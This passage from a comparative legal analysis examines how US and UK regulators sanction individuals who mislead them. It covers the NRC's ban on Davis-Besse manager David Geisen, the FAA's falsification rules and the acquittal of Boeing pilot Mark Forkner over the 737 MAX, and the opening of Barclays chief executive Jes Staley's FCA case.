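| David Geisen | Manager of design engineering | Approved all three letters; presented the inspections to the NRC | 5 years, later set aside |
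| Dale Miller | Regulatory affairs compliance supervisor | Accused of deliberately providing inaccurate and incomplete information on cleaning and inspection | 5 years |
| Steven Moffitt | Technical services director | Faced the same accusation as Miller; was Geisen's superior | 5 years |

Moffitt was the most senior of the five. None of the orders was against the site's vice president or the company's chief operating officer. The staff had to show that each person knew the information was wrong, which is harder to show for people further from the drafting. According to Geisen, Moffitt wanted his managers to focus on the big picture and not get preoccupied with details.

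Goyal's case is odd because he had written in an internal memo in June 2001 that flange leakage in 2000 had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles. Two months later he helped draft a letter that left this out. The memo made it hard for him to deny knowing about the problem, but it also meant that he had told his managers.

Siemaszko maintained that he was a whistleblower, and some of the evidence in Geisen's case supports this. During the 2000 shutdown he reported that his first attempt to clean the head had failed. An August 2001 email mentioned a system engineer who wanted three large holes cut in the surrounding structure so that staff could see and clean the head properly. Siemaszko was the system engineer assigned to the head, so the request was probably his. He then helped draft the September letter, and a federal jury convicted him too in 2008. A rule on misreporting has to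 deal with people who press for repairs inside a company but still help mislead its regulator. Punishing such a person heavily might discourage colleagues from raising problems, but ignoring the letter would let an internal complaint excuse a misleading report.

### How the NRC chose five years

A panel of NRC staff proposed Geisen's ban in August 2005. The NRC's *SDP/EA Request & Strategy Form* (2005), an internal record of the panel's decision, gives two reasons for the ban's length: the significance of the events at Davis-Besse, and the fact that the NRC had already barred another former employee of the plant, evidently Siemaszko, for five years for "equally significant acts of deliberate misconduct".

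The panel matched Geisen's ban to Siemaszko's. Treating colleagues alike is sensible, but Siemaszko was still contesting his order, so neither ban had been tested. In its short explanation, the panel did not mention whether Geisen had gained anything or how far senior management shared the blame, both of which the NRC had promised in 1990 to consider. The significance of the events is also a questionable guide to one person's fault, because Geisen would have known just as much when he approved the letters if the reactor head had turned out to be sound.

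The staff's lawyers gave a broader comparison in their hearing filing, *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Clark, Ghasemian and Sexton, 2009), which included a list of people who had received sanctions of five years or more since 1993. Geisen's lawyers counted 50 five-year bans on the list, including three from Davis-Besse. They argued that in 44 of the other 47 the staff had direct evidence of intent, such as a confession or destroyed records, whereas the case against Geisen depended on inference.

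### What Geisen knew

The order against Geisen listed seven pieces of evidence that he knew about the deposits. In April 2000 he signed off on a report that boron was stopping a camera from going all the way in at one position. He also signed Goyal's memo of June 2001. In September 2001 he reviewed a consultant's report that deposits "of considerable depth" remained on top of the head after the 2000 shutdown.

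The most damaging item was a record of an interview with another consultant on 27 March 2002, three weeks after the company found the cavity. According to the record, Geisen learned that the head was not completely clean when he reviewed inspection videos in August 2001 to prepare for dealing with the NRC. He approved the first letter on 28 August, so if the recorded date of the review was right, he probably knew then that the letter was misleading.

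Geisen replied that the staff were treating everything that had reached his inbox as if he had it in mind when he signed. He supervised about 42 people and received 15 to 40 emails a day. Goyal had copied him on emails and trip reports about nozzle cracking, but had written them mainly for other people, and nobody had marked any of them as needing action. Geisen had not helped to draft the September letter. He said that he read the final version and approved it after checking that the right specialists had signed it. He had authorised hot water for the cleaning in 2000 and believed that it had worked.

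Geisen's lawyers called the staff's method "imputation". They argued that a company can be held responsible for what any of its employees knew, but a person only for what he himself knew at the time. This argument is strongest for the September letter and harder to accept for October, when Geisen himself was describing the inspections to the NRC. Even then the evidence was ambiguous, because he labelled the photographs from his own understanding of the inspections and from conversations with a former system engineer, and could have mislabelled them by mistake.

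Geisen signed company approval forms that listed him as the manager responsible for making sure that the responses were complete and accurate. He says he largely checked that others had done their tasks. A regulator relying on the letter would reasonably expect more than that, but falling short of it is carelessness, which section 50.5 does not cover.

### The board's split decision

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board heard five days of evidence in December 2008 and set the ban aside on 28 August 2009 (LBP-09-24). According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), a later ruling by the same three judges, the majority held that the staff had not shown that Geisen probably knew his statements were false. The majority gave no weight to the record of the March 2002 interview because it was "irrefutably inconsistent" with other evidence about what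 he had been doing in August 2001.

Judge Roy Hawkens dissented. He thought the staff had proved Geisen's knowledge from documents that Geisen admitted he had "read, closely reviewed, discussed, or approved". Even the majority acknowledged an "abundance of circumstantial evidence" and understood why investigators had focused on Geisen.

The Commission upheld the majority on 27 August 2010, in CLI-10-23, because the outcome depended heavily on whether the judges believed Geisen and there was evidence on both sides. It had "no doubt" that the board could have inferred that Geisen knowingly misled the NRC, and it declined to say whether it would have reached the majority's findings itself. The ruling lifted the ban without establishing that he had been honest.

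### Why the conviction did not decide the case

Prosecutors had indicted Geisen in January 2006, about two weeks after the NRC issued its order. In 2007 a jury convicted him on three counts of concealing a material fact and making false statements, and acquitted him on two others. In May 2008 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, including four months of home confinement. According to Clark and colleagues, a condition of the sentence barred him from working in the nuclear power industry. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2010.

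US law normally prevents a convicted person from disputing in a later civil case any fact the jury had to find in order to convict. This rule, called collateral estoppel, also applies in NRC proceedings. The NRC staff tried to use it for the letter of 30 October, which contained the wrongly labelled photographs. If they had succeeded, Geisen could no longer have denied before the board that he knew the letter was wrong.

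The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict Geisen if he knew the statements were false or if he had been deliberately ignorant of their falsity. The jury returned a general verdict, so it was unclear which of these it had found. The NRC's rule, Section 50.5, covers actual knowledge, and the staff conceded that it does not cover deliberate ignorance. Because the jury might have convicted Geisen for deliberate ignorance alone, both the board and the Commission held that the verdict did not establish that he knew the statements were false.

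The staff replied that nothing in the evidence suggested Geisen had taken steps to avoid learning about the deposits, so the jury had probably found actual knowledge. The board agreed that the evidence before it did not fit a case of deliberate ignorance. But a probable finding is not enough for collateral estoppel, which requires that the jury necessarily found the fact. The Sixth Circuit further weakened the staff's argument by holding that the evidence could support either actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance.

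A jury had convicted Geisen beyond reasonable doubt, but an NRC board then cleared him under the lower civil standard. The NRC called this an "anomaly". The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the jury could convict on a state of mind that the board could not consider, and the board made its own judgement of Geisen as a witness. The trial judge had also described the case as close.

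### A ban without a hearing for almost three years

The NRC staff issued Geisen's ban in January 2006, more than two years after the agency's investigators finished their report in August 2003, and it took effect at once. He asked for a speedy hearing the following month. The staff wanted to postpone it because they feared it would interfere with the criminal case. The board and the Commission refused in 2006, but in 2007, after a second request, the Commission agreed to wait for the verdict. When the hearing began in December 2008, Geisen had been under the ban for almost three years.

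Unlike Joseph Shea, who did so successfully in 2020, Geisen never challenged the immediate effect of the order against him. Judge Michael Farrar, who was in the majority, pointed out how hard a challenge would have been. The rules seemed to require a person to produce evidence against the charges within 20 days of the order, unless the NRC allowed longer, and perhaps to prove that the order was unfounded. His complaint led to the changes that later helped Shea. Hawkens would have upheld the ban, but he noted that the staff had had "ample time" to hear from Geisen before imposing it.

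The ban had lasted nearly 44 months when the board ruled for Geisen. The Commission agreed a year later, when little more than four months of the original five years remained. Geisen may not have been able to return to the industry any sooner as a result. If the court's employment condition lasted for his whole probation, it ran until May 2011, four months after the NRC's ban would have ended.

Geisen then asked the NRC to pay more than $250,000 in legal costs, under a law that lets some people who win against the government recover such costs. The board refused in March 2011. It held that the law did not cover this kind of hearing and that, even if it did, the staff's case had been reasonable enough to rule out an award. FirstEnergy had agreed to provide lawyers for Geisen at its own expense unless it later decided that he had engaged in deliberate misconduct. An employee without that protection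 might have had to accept the ban, even with a good defence. But an employee who depends on the company for a lawyer also has a reason not to blame more senior managers.

### The proposal to cover deliberate ignorance

A few days after upholding the board, the Commission told its lawyers to review how criminal cases affect NRC enforcement and how much a person must know to break section 50.5. In 2014 the NRC proposed adding deliberate ignorance to the rule, using the Supreme Court's two-part test from *Global-Tech*. The change would have let a board rely on a verdict like Geisen's, because either of the jury's possible findings, actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance, would have established a violation of the rule.

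In *NEI Comments on Proposed Changes to Deliberate Misconduct and Immediate Effectives Rules*, Ginsberg (2014) objected on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association. She argued that the standard was vague and subjective, and that NRC staff might use it against people who had merely been careless. Fear of this could discourage people from working in the industry. She also thought that the NRC had misread its only example, because the staff had always accused Geisen of actual knowledge, and his defence was that he believed what he had told the NRC.

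This last point is a good one. If the wider rule had been in force in 2009, the staff could have used the verdict to win on the October letter without proving Geisen's knowledge again. But on the board's reading of the evidence, he was guilty of neither lying nor deliberate ignorance. The amendment would have made the NRC's result match the jury's without answering the doubts of the judges who had heard him. Still, many agencies and courts rely on earlier convictions, and it is not obvious why the NRC should have to prove again what a jury has already found.

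Six organisations and individuals commented, and five opposed the change. The exception was James Lieberman, who had also petitioned the NRC to widen its accuracy rules. He thought the proposed wording clearly separated deliberate ignorance from recklessness, and he asked the NRC to publish worked examples.

The NRC dropped the amendment in October 2015. In *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), its final rule on the parts it kept, the agency maintained that its definition had been correct. But it expected staff to struggle to establish what people had privately believed, and it already had to distinguish deliberate violations from those involving careless disregard. It also expected few cases to depend on whether someone had known the truth or avoided it, because evidence that someone avoided it usually suggests that they knew it.

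That is true of the engineer who asks the technician to hold on to the weld video, since few people would ask that without a good idea of what the video showed. A board could infer knowledge from the request, but it would not have to. The board in Geisen's case declined to infer knowledge even from a memo he had signed.

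## Aviation: pilots' licences and the Boeing 737 MAX

In US aviation, someone who falsifies a safety record usually risks losing a licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics and others need for their work, and it can revoke them over a single deliberate lie. Revocation can be much quicker than an NRC ban, but it doesn't affect people who hold no certificate. Many of the engineers and managers who deal with the FAA for aircraft manufacturers don't need one. When prosecutors concluded that Boeing had misled the FAA about its 737 MAX airliner, they charged one employee, the chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, with fraud. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

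### The rules on falsified records

A 1938 law made falsification a crime but gave the authorities no administrative sanction for it. The FAA has had rules against falsification since the mid-1960s, but it added them piecemeal. In Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 61.59 covered pilots' applications and records, section 67.403 covered applications for medical certificates, and section 43.12 covered maintenance records. The rules differed in what they prohibited and in the penalties they allowed, and many parts of the regulations had no such rule.

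The FAA replaced its earlier falsification rules with a single set, sections 3.401 to 3.405, in *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), a final rule that took effect on 3 November 2025. Section 3.403 prohibits fraudulent or intentionally false statements, copying or altering a document for a fraudulent purpose, and knowingly omitting a material fact, so it would apply to a maintenance entry as incomplete as the weld letter. It covers documents that people submit to the FAA and those they only keep to show that they followed the rules. The metal data plate on a part also counts as a document. According to *FAA consolidates and expands falsification scheme*, an article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the new rule covers 34 parts of the regulations that the old ones did not, including part 25, which sets the design standards for airliners.

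To prove intentional falsification, the FAA must show that the person made a false representation, that it concerned a material fact, and that the person knew it was false. The FAA takes these elements from *Hart v. McLucas*, a 1976 appeals court decision. Fraud requires two more, an intent to deceive and action by someone who relied on the statement. Because the rule prohibits intentional falsification as well as fraud, the FAA does not usually have to prove the extra two. A mechanic who knowingly records an inspection that never happened can therefore be penalised even if nobody read the log.

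The FAA can impose a civil penalty on a person who lies, or act against any certificate that person holds, even one unrelated to the lie. A pilot who lies on a medical form can therefore lose their pilot certificate too.

### A pilot who did not disclose an arrest

Kenneth Cooper did not disclose an alcohol-related arrest involving a motor vehicle when he applied for the medical certificate that pilots need to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revoked his medical and pilot certificates. He appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates crashes and hears appeals against the FAA, and then to a federal appeals court. According to Judge Rogers, who wrote the court's opinion, the NTSB affirmed the revocation because it concluded that Cooper had made an intentionally false statement.

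The first two elements are simple in a case like this. An applicant who leaves out an arrest when the form asks about arrests has given a false answer, and an arrest involving alcohol could affect a decision about whether someone is medically fit to fly. The third is easier to dispute, since an applicant might misread a long form or copy last year's answers, but people rarely forget being arrested. The FAA also asks applicants about their own lives, so it doesn't have to reconstruct what they knew from memos and emails, as the NRC staff tried to do with David Geisen at Davis-Besse. A regulator can make lies easier to prove by asking specific questions of the person who is bound to know the answer.

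The FAA revoked Cooper's certificates in an emergency order. Under section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code, an appeal to the NTSB normally suspends a revocation until the Board rules. If the FAA declares an emergency, the revocation takes effect immediately, but the Board must decide the appeal within 60 days. Geisen waited nearly 44 months for a ruling on his ban. An innocent pilot therefore has a much better chance than someone in Geisen's position of returning to work before running out of money.

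A pilot whose certificate the FAA has revoked must normally wait a year before applying for a new one. This is shorter than the five-year bans in nuclear cases, but it rules out all of the pilot's flying work. By contrast, Joseph Shea, whom the NRC barred from licensed nuclear activities, kept a job elsewhere in his company.

The FAA defends these powers by arguing that a person who falsifies records lacks the "care, judgment, and responsibility" to hold a certificate. This argument about character justifies revocation even when the lie was harmless. It is a weaker reason for acting before a hearing, because a pilot who hid an old arrest may have flown safely ever since. The better reason is probably that the FAA cannot assess the risk until it has the true medical history.

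### Honest mistakes in aviation records

The FAA originally proposed to go further. Its 2024 proposal would have prohibited materially incorrect statements and omissions even when the person didn't know about the error, and allowed action against any certificate the person held. Seven industry associations objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from voluntarily reporting safety problems. They also thought it too harsh to let the FAA act against certificates it had not issued in reliance on the mistake.

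The FAA largely gave way. Under the final rule, an honest error is no longer a violation, although the agency may still withdraw the approval that the error affected. For instance, if it approved an aircraft design based on wrong test data, it can withdraw that approval, and the manufacturer can reapply with corrected data. This seems sensible, because nobody should keep an approval that rests on wrong facts, but an engineer's honest mistake in one application is no reason to doubt the others.

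Maintenance staff get similar treatment. A mechanic who discovers a mistake after signing an entry has not falsified it and can correct the record with a note, according to AviationPros' *Brett Levanto Explains the FAA’s New Rules on Falsification*. The Department of Transportation's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* records that the FAA also had to publish a correction, after it accidentally deleted three whole sections of the regulations instead of one paragraph from each.

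### Staff with no certificate to lose

Before an airliner can enter service, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate to the manufacturer. The engineer who analyses what happens when a sensor fails and the manager who decides which parts of that analysis to send to the FAA may hold no certificate of their own.

If that engineer lies, section 3.403 probably applies, since under it "no person" may make an intentionally false statement. The engineer could reply that the rule covers only people subject to the certification requirements, and that the company, not the engineer, is subject to them. Even if this argument fails, the FAA has nothing to revoke. It can seek a civil penalty, but the rule doesn't let it bar an unlicensed person from the industry, as the NRC can. The FAA could act against the company's type certificate instead, but that might ground every aircraft of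 the design, and airlines that had done nothing wrong would bear much of the cost.

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees check designs and approve work on its behalf, and it can withdraw that authority, so they have something to lose. But these are people the agency already trusts, and an employee who wants to mislead it may have no such role.

A similar gap exists in criminal law. Section 46310 of the U.S. Code provides for up to five years in prison for intentionally falsifying or concealing a material fact in safety records, but it applies only to air carriers and their staff, so it covers an airline's maintenance manager but not a manufacturer's design manager. Prosecutors can use the general false-statements offence, 18 U.S.C. 1001, against either. However, the FAA argued in its 2025 rule that this offence cannot adequately replace administrative sanctions. It was answering a comment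 about private pilots' medical declarations, but the argument applies at least as well to the people who design airliners, for whom prosecution is often the only serious threat.

### What Mark Forkner told the FAA

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of its 737. Its larger engines sat differently under the wings, which made the nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn. Airline passengers would never experience this turn, but the FAA uses it to test whether aircraft meet its standards. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

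One group at the FAA decides whether a new version of an aircraft is airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need to move to it from the old version. The Aircraft Evaluation Group grades this training from A, the lightest, to E. Level B requires at most a computer course, while anything higher could require sessions in a full flight simulator. Boeing wanted Level B. According to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, simulator training could have cost the company up to $1 million per aircraft.

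Forkner became chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX in early 2014, and his job included telling the Aircraft Evaluation Group how the new version differed from the old one. He felt the commercial pressure, writing in a December 2014 email that losing Level B would "be thrown squarely on my shoulders" and joking that people would blame him for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars.

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021) gives the prosecution's account of what followed. In June 2015 Boeing employees told the FAA group that MCAS would operate only in high-speed turns, at Mach 0.7 to 0.8 (70 to 80% of the speed of sound). Forkner attended the briefing and went over the point again with an FAA employee that day. In August 2016 the group provisionally chose Level B.

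By then the description was out of date, because Boeing had changed MCAS in March. On 15 November 2016 Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at about Mach 0.2, a speed that airliners commonly reach around take-off and landing. He told a colleague in a text conversation that the software was "running rampant", then wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Prosecutors said Forkner then contacted a senior Boeing engineer, who confirmed that MCAS was no longer limited to high-speed turns.

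They accused him of misleading the FAA group three times after that:

- Shortly after the simulator session, an FAA employee asked him how it had gone, and he did not mention the change.
- On 22 November he had Boeing send edits to the group's draft training report, proposing to delete every reference to MCAS. The reason he gave was "We agreed to not reference MCAS since it's outside [the] normal operating envelope".
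- On 17 January 2017 he asked again for the deletion, and this time wrote that MCAS was "way outside" the normal envelope.

The FAA group removed MCAS from its report, confirmed Level B and published the report on 5 July 2017. Two days later Forkner emailed copies to major US airlines, whose manuals and training materials also left MCAS out. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. MCAS had been operating shortly before both crashes. The FAA group learned only after the first crash that the software could operate at low speeds.

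In the first of these statements, Forkner only stayed silent, if the allegation is true. The second was correct that the FAA group had agreed to leave MCAS out, but wrong that the system operated outside normal flight, since it could operate just after take-off. The prosecution therefore had more than an omission to rely on, provided it could show that Forkner knew about the change.

The text conversation contains evidence for both sides on that question. "Unknowingly" suggests he had believed what he heard and repeated in 2015. But the same message suggests he knew by the evening of 15 November that the FAA had the wrong information, and he sent his two requests after that date. Prosecutors alleged that he not only failed to correct the record but also used the outdated description to get MCAS removed from the report.

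### The charges and the acquittal

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on six counts. Two were for making false statements about an aircraft part when he sent the FAA's report to two airlines. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed both in February 2022 because the law covered only tangible parts. He wrote that MCAS, the software controlling the tail, is "intangible computer code" (quoted in Business Recorder).

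The other four counts were for wire fraud, the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Each count was based on an electronic invoice that Boeing sent to one of the two airlines for a 737 MAX between August 2017 and June 2018. Prosecutors alleged that Forkner deceived the FAA so that airlines would buy the aircraft without knowing about MCAS or how he had kept it out of the report, and that this protected Boeing's revenue.

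This was an indirect way to prosecute someone for misleading a safety regulator. None of the six counts was for making a false statement to the FAA under section 1001. The prosecutors had to show that Forkner intended to defraud the airlines, and the first invoice came seven months after the last of his alleged false statements. A jury that believed he had misled the FAA to avoid trouble at work could still have acquitted him of trying to cheat the airlines. The advantage for prosecutors was a higher maximum penalty, 20 years in prison for each count of wire fraud compared with five for most false statements.

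Forkner's lawyers said in Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), slides for a legal conference, that he did not learn of the change to MCAS, that the FAA already knew about it, and that it was immaterial. According to Courthouse News, they also argued that his co-workers had withheld the change from him and that he was an easy scapegoat. Koenig (2022), in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, reported their claim that officials at Boeing and the FAA were trying to avoid blame for the crashes.

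The claim that Forkner never learned of the change is hard to reconcile with the text conversation, but not impossible. He had added that MCAS being active at low speed was "at least" what a simulator engineer thought was happening, so he might have taken the episode for a fault in the simulator. The prosecution answered with the senior engineer's confirmation. The defence slides list a phone call beside the chat, presumably the one in which the engineer confirmed the change.

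The FAA's airworthiness and training staff worked in separate groups, so one group may have known that Boeing had extended MCAS while the other still relied on the 2015 briefing. A company employee might then honestly believe that "the FAA" knew. Stacey Klein, an FAA official, testified that Forkner had bullied her team during meetings about training. Prosecutors told the jury that her team first learned of the problem after the Lion Air crash.

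On 23 March 2022, the fourth day of the trial, the jury acquitted Forkner on all four remaining counts. The Justice Department has added a note of the acquittal to its press release, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Courthouse News reported that the jurors took less than an hour, while CBS News reported less than two. They evidently did not find the case close, but it is impossible to tell from a general verdict whether they doubted that Forkner knew about the change, that it mattered, or that he meant to defraud the airlines.

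An agency with a rule like the NRC's section 50.5 could have made the same allegations under the lower civil standard of proof, without mentioning the airlines' money. It would still have had to prove what Forkner knew. Geisen's case suggests that it might have lost too, although the NRC staff had no evidence from Geisen as direct as Forkner's message about lying to regulators.

### The corporate case from 2021 to 2026

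The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021, nine months before it charged Forkner. The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the Aircraft Evaluation Group's work. Prosecutors at once agreed to drop it after three years if Boeing paid a settlement and complied with conditions, an arrangement known as a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of:

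- $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines;
- $500 million for a fund for crash victims' families;
- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

In the agreement, the Justice Department attributed the offence to two of Boeing's 737 MAX technical pilots, who it said had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. Prosecutors also accepted that senior management had not facilitated the offence. They then charged only one of the pilots, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him. The acquittal is compatible with the agreement because Forkner was not a party to it and could contest facts that Boeing had conceded. A company has good commercial reasons to settle even if it doubts part of the prosecution's account, and its directors would be more comfortable with an account that blames two technical pilots than with most alternatives. This gives the scapegoat argument some force, but the technical pilots were the people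 who dealt with the FAA group, so any investigation would have started with them.

The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached its obligations, and the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor, who was also handling this case, rejected the deal and told the parties to negotiate again.

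A new agreement in May 2025 required no guilty plea. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing agreed to pay a new fine of $243.6 million, put another $444.5 million into a fund for victims' families (about $1.3 million for each person killed), and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. Prosecutors told the court that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. They had already lost the only trial about these events, and a trial of Boeing would probably have relied on much of the same evidence.

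O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought he had no authority to refuse, but wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Families of the victims appealed on the ground that prosecutors had failed to consult them properly. A federal appeals court ruled against them on 31 March 2026, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reported. At a hearing in February, Boeing's lawyer had said that more than 60 other families supported the deal. The court refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

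Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, called this a bait-and-switch in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Fifth Circuit had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was premature, and now told them it was too late. Cassell is an advocate, but O'Connor had agreed with him in 2022 that prosecutors broke the law by negotiating the first agreement without consulting the families.

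Boeing agreed to plead guilty but has not been convicted over what it told the FAA. Its two criminal fines total $487.2 million. At $1 million per aircraft, simulator training would have cost that much after about 490 deliveries, a modest number for one of Boeing's best-selling models. The compensation payments and the long grounding of the fleet must have hurt the company far more than the fines, but they resulted from the crashes. If the FAA had discovered the omission in 2017, before the crashes, Boeing would probably have paid much less.

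### More senior staff at Boeing

Forkner, a technical pilot, was prosecuted over statements to the safety regulator. At the time of his acquittal, he was the only person prosecutors had charged over the crashes. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive until December 2019, later paid $1 million to settle a civil case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. That case accused him of misleading investors, rather than the safety regulator, about the safety of the 737 MAX after the crashes. He settled without admitting or denying the findings.

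Shareholders also sued current and former Boeing directors and officers in a Delaware court over safety and manufacturing problems that led up to the 2024 door-panel accident. The court dismissed the suit, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. The suit concerned oversight of the company rather than misleading the FAA.

If Forkner's defence was true, a rule against knowing falsehoods would not cover the most serious failure at Boeing. Engineers extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, but by that account the employee responsible for describing the aircraft to the FAA's training group did not find out. A large company can mislead its regulator without anyone lying if the people who change a design don't talk to the people who describe it.

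### The 2020 law on safety-critical information

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It added a disclosure duty that now appears in section 44704(e) of U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. A company that holds or seeks a type certificate for an airliner must give the FAA "safety critical information" about the aircraft. This includes:

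- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew;
- the same details for autopilots and automatic throttles;
- any failure that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling fault that the aircraft needs software to correct;
- safety assessments of these systems.

The first item describes MCAS almost exactly, and the fourth covers the reason Boeing installed it. The company must also report any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what it has told the FAA. Had this duty applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to disclose that MCAS now operated at low speeds, whether or not Forkner knew. A company that knowingly breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. When setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the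 information without disclosing it.

Paragraph (5) applies to any individual who, while acting for a company that holds or seeks a type certificate, knowingly makes a false statement about any of the listed matters. If that person holds an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of US pilot certificate, the FAA must revoke it. The agency may also impose a civil penalty under its general penalty rules.

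The mandatory revocation would fall mainly on technical and test pilots. Forkner held such a job, and Congress seems to have had his case in mind. A software engineer who deliberately misdescribed MCAS would probably not hold the certificate. On the most natural reading, the FAA could still fine the engineer, because the penalty is for the false statement. But paragraph (5) defines the violation in the same sentence as the revocation, so one could argue that the fine applies only to certificate holders. Either way, the harshest sanction depends on whether the person is an airline-qualified pilot, which has little to do with how serious the lie was.

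Paragraph (5) is also limited to false statements. The company must disclose the listed information, but an individual who knowingly leaves something out has not clearly broken the rule for individuals. After the Supreme Court's decision in Patrick Thompson's case, a court might well refuse to treat a misleading silence as a false statement. Paragraph (5) could cover two of the three things Forkner allegedly did after the simulator session, the written requests, but probably not the third, his silence when the FAA employee asked about the session.

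The FAA appears not to have used paragraph (5) against anyone in any public case. The law is fairly new, and new airliner designs are rare. The agency has also been slow to write detailed rules for the disclosure duty. It published a draft, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), and still described it as a proposal in September 2025, although it had earlier issued a notice to its staff on applying the duty.

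The general falsification rule of November 2025 may be more useful to the FAA. It covers knowing omissions as well as false statements, applies to the design standards for airliners, and allows action against any certificate a person holds. But it does not require the FAA to act, whereas paragraph (5) makes revocation compulsory. Under either provision, an engineer without a certificate who deliberately misled the FAA could pay a fine and take the same job at another manufacturer. The NRC had the same problem with unlicensed nuclear workers before 1991.

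## Barclays' former chief executive: barred over a letter to the UK regulator

UK financial regulators approve a bank's most senior people before they start work and can later ban them from the industry. They banned Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from December 2015 to October 2021, for misleading them. In October 2019 the bank told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in a letter that Staley had not been close to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, and that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays. Both statements were wrong. Staley had approved the letter, though he had neither written nor signed it.

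The letter concerned Staley's conduct and fitness for his job, and nobody's physical safety depended on it. The FCA did not allege that he took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them. The case is relevant to safety reports because the FCA was in much the same position as the NRC at Davis-Besse. It had to decide whether to look further, and a letter from the company persuaded it not to.

### Approval, certification and conduct rules

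After the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators struggled to hold senior bankers to account, partly because it was often unclear who had been in charge of what. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016 and to most other regulated financial firms by the end of 2019.

A bank must get a regulator's approval before anyone takes up a senior management role, such as chief executive, chair or head of risk. The regulator is either the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Each application includes a written statement of the person's responsibilities. If the bank later breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can act against the manager, but it must prove that they didn't take the steps that someone in the post could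 reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

Below that level, the bank itself must certify once a year that employees whose jobs could cause significant harm, such as traders and investment advisers, are still fit to do them.

Conduct rules apply to senior managers and to most other staff. The FCA accused Staley of breaking three of them, which the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) sets out:

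- Individual Conduct Rule 1: "You must act with integrity."
- Individual Conduct Rule 3: a person must be open and cooperative with regulators.
- Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4: a senior manager must disclose any information that a regulator would reasonably expect to hear about, even if the regulator has not asked.

Carelessness alone does not break the rule requiring integrity, but the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that hears challenges to FCA decisions, said that someone could break either of the other two rules by failing to take reasonable care over a statement. The NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct does not cover carelessness. In the weld case, a UK regulator could ask whether a careful vice president would have read more than the summary.

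Section 56 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA ban anyone who appears to it not to be "a fit and proper person" from some or all kinds of regulated work. The FCA looks mainly at honesty, integrity and reputation, at competence, and at financial soundness. It also considers how much risk the person poses to consumers and to confidence in the financial system. A broken rule is only one of the factors it weighs in judging fitness.

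### How the letter took shape

Staley met Epstein in 1999 or 2000, when Staley ran JPMorgan's private bank and Epstein was a client. After US authorities arrested Epstein in July 2019, newspapers wrote about his connection with Staley. On 15 August, Jonathan Davidson, the FCA director who supervised Barclays, spoke by telephone to the bank's chairman, Nigel Higgins, for less than seven minutes. Davidson asked Higgins to write to the FCA about how the bank had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in the relationship.

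The bank's general counsel, Bob Hoyt, drafted the letter. He started from speaking notes that Staley had used in September to explain himself to the trustees of Bowdoin College, his old university. The notes described Staley and Epstein as "professionally fairly close" over seven or eight years, with limited contact after Epstein's conviction in 2008. Hoyt's first draft for the FCA, which Staley never saw, repeated the phrase. A colleague called Wiggins crossed it out because, according to Hoyt, she thought it had little to do with what the FCA wanted to know.

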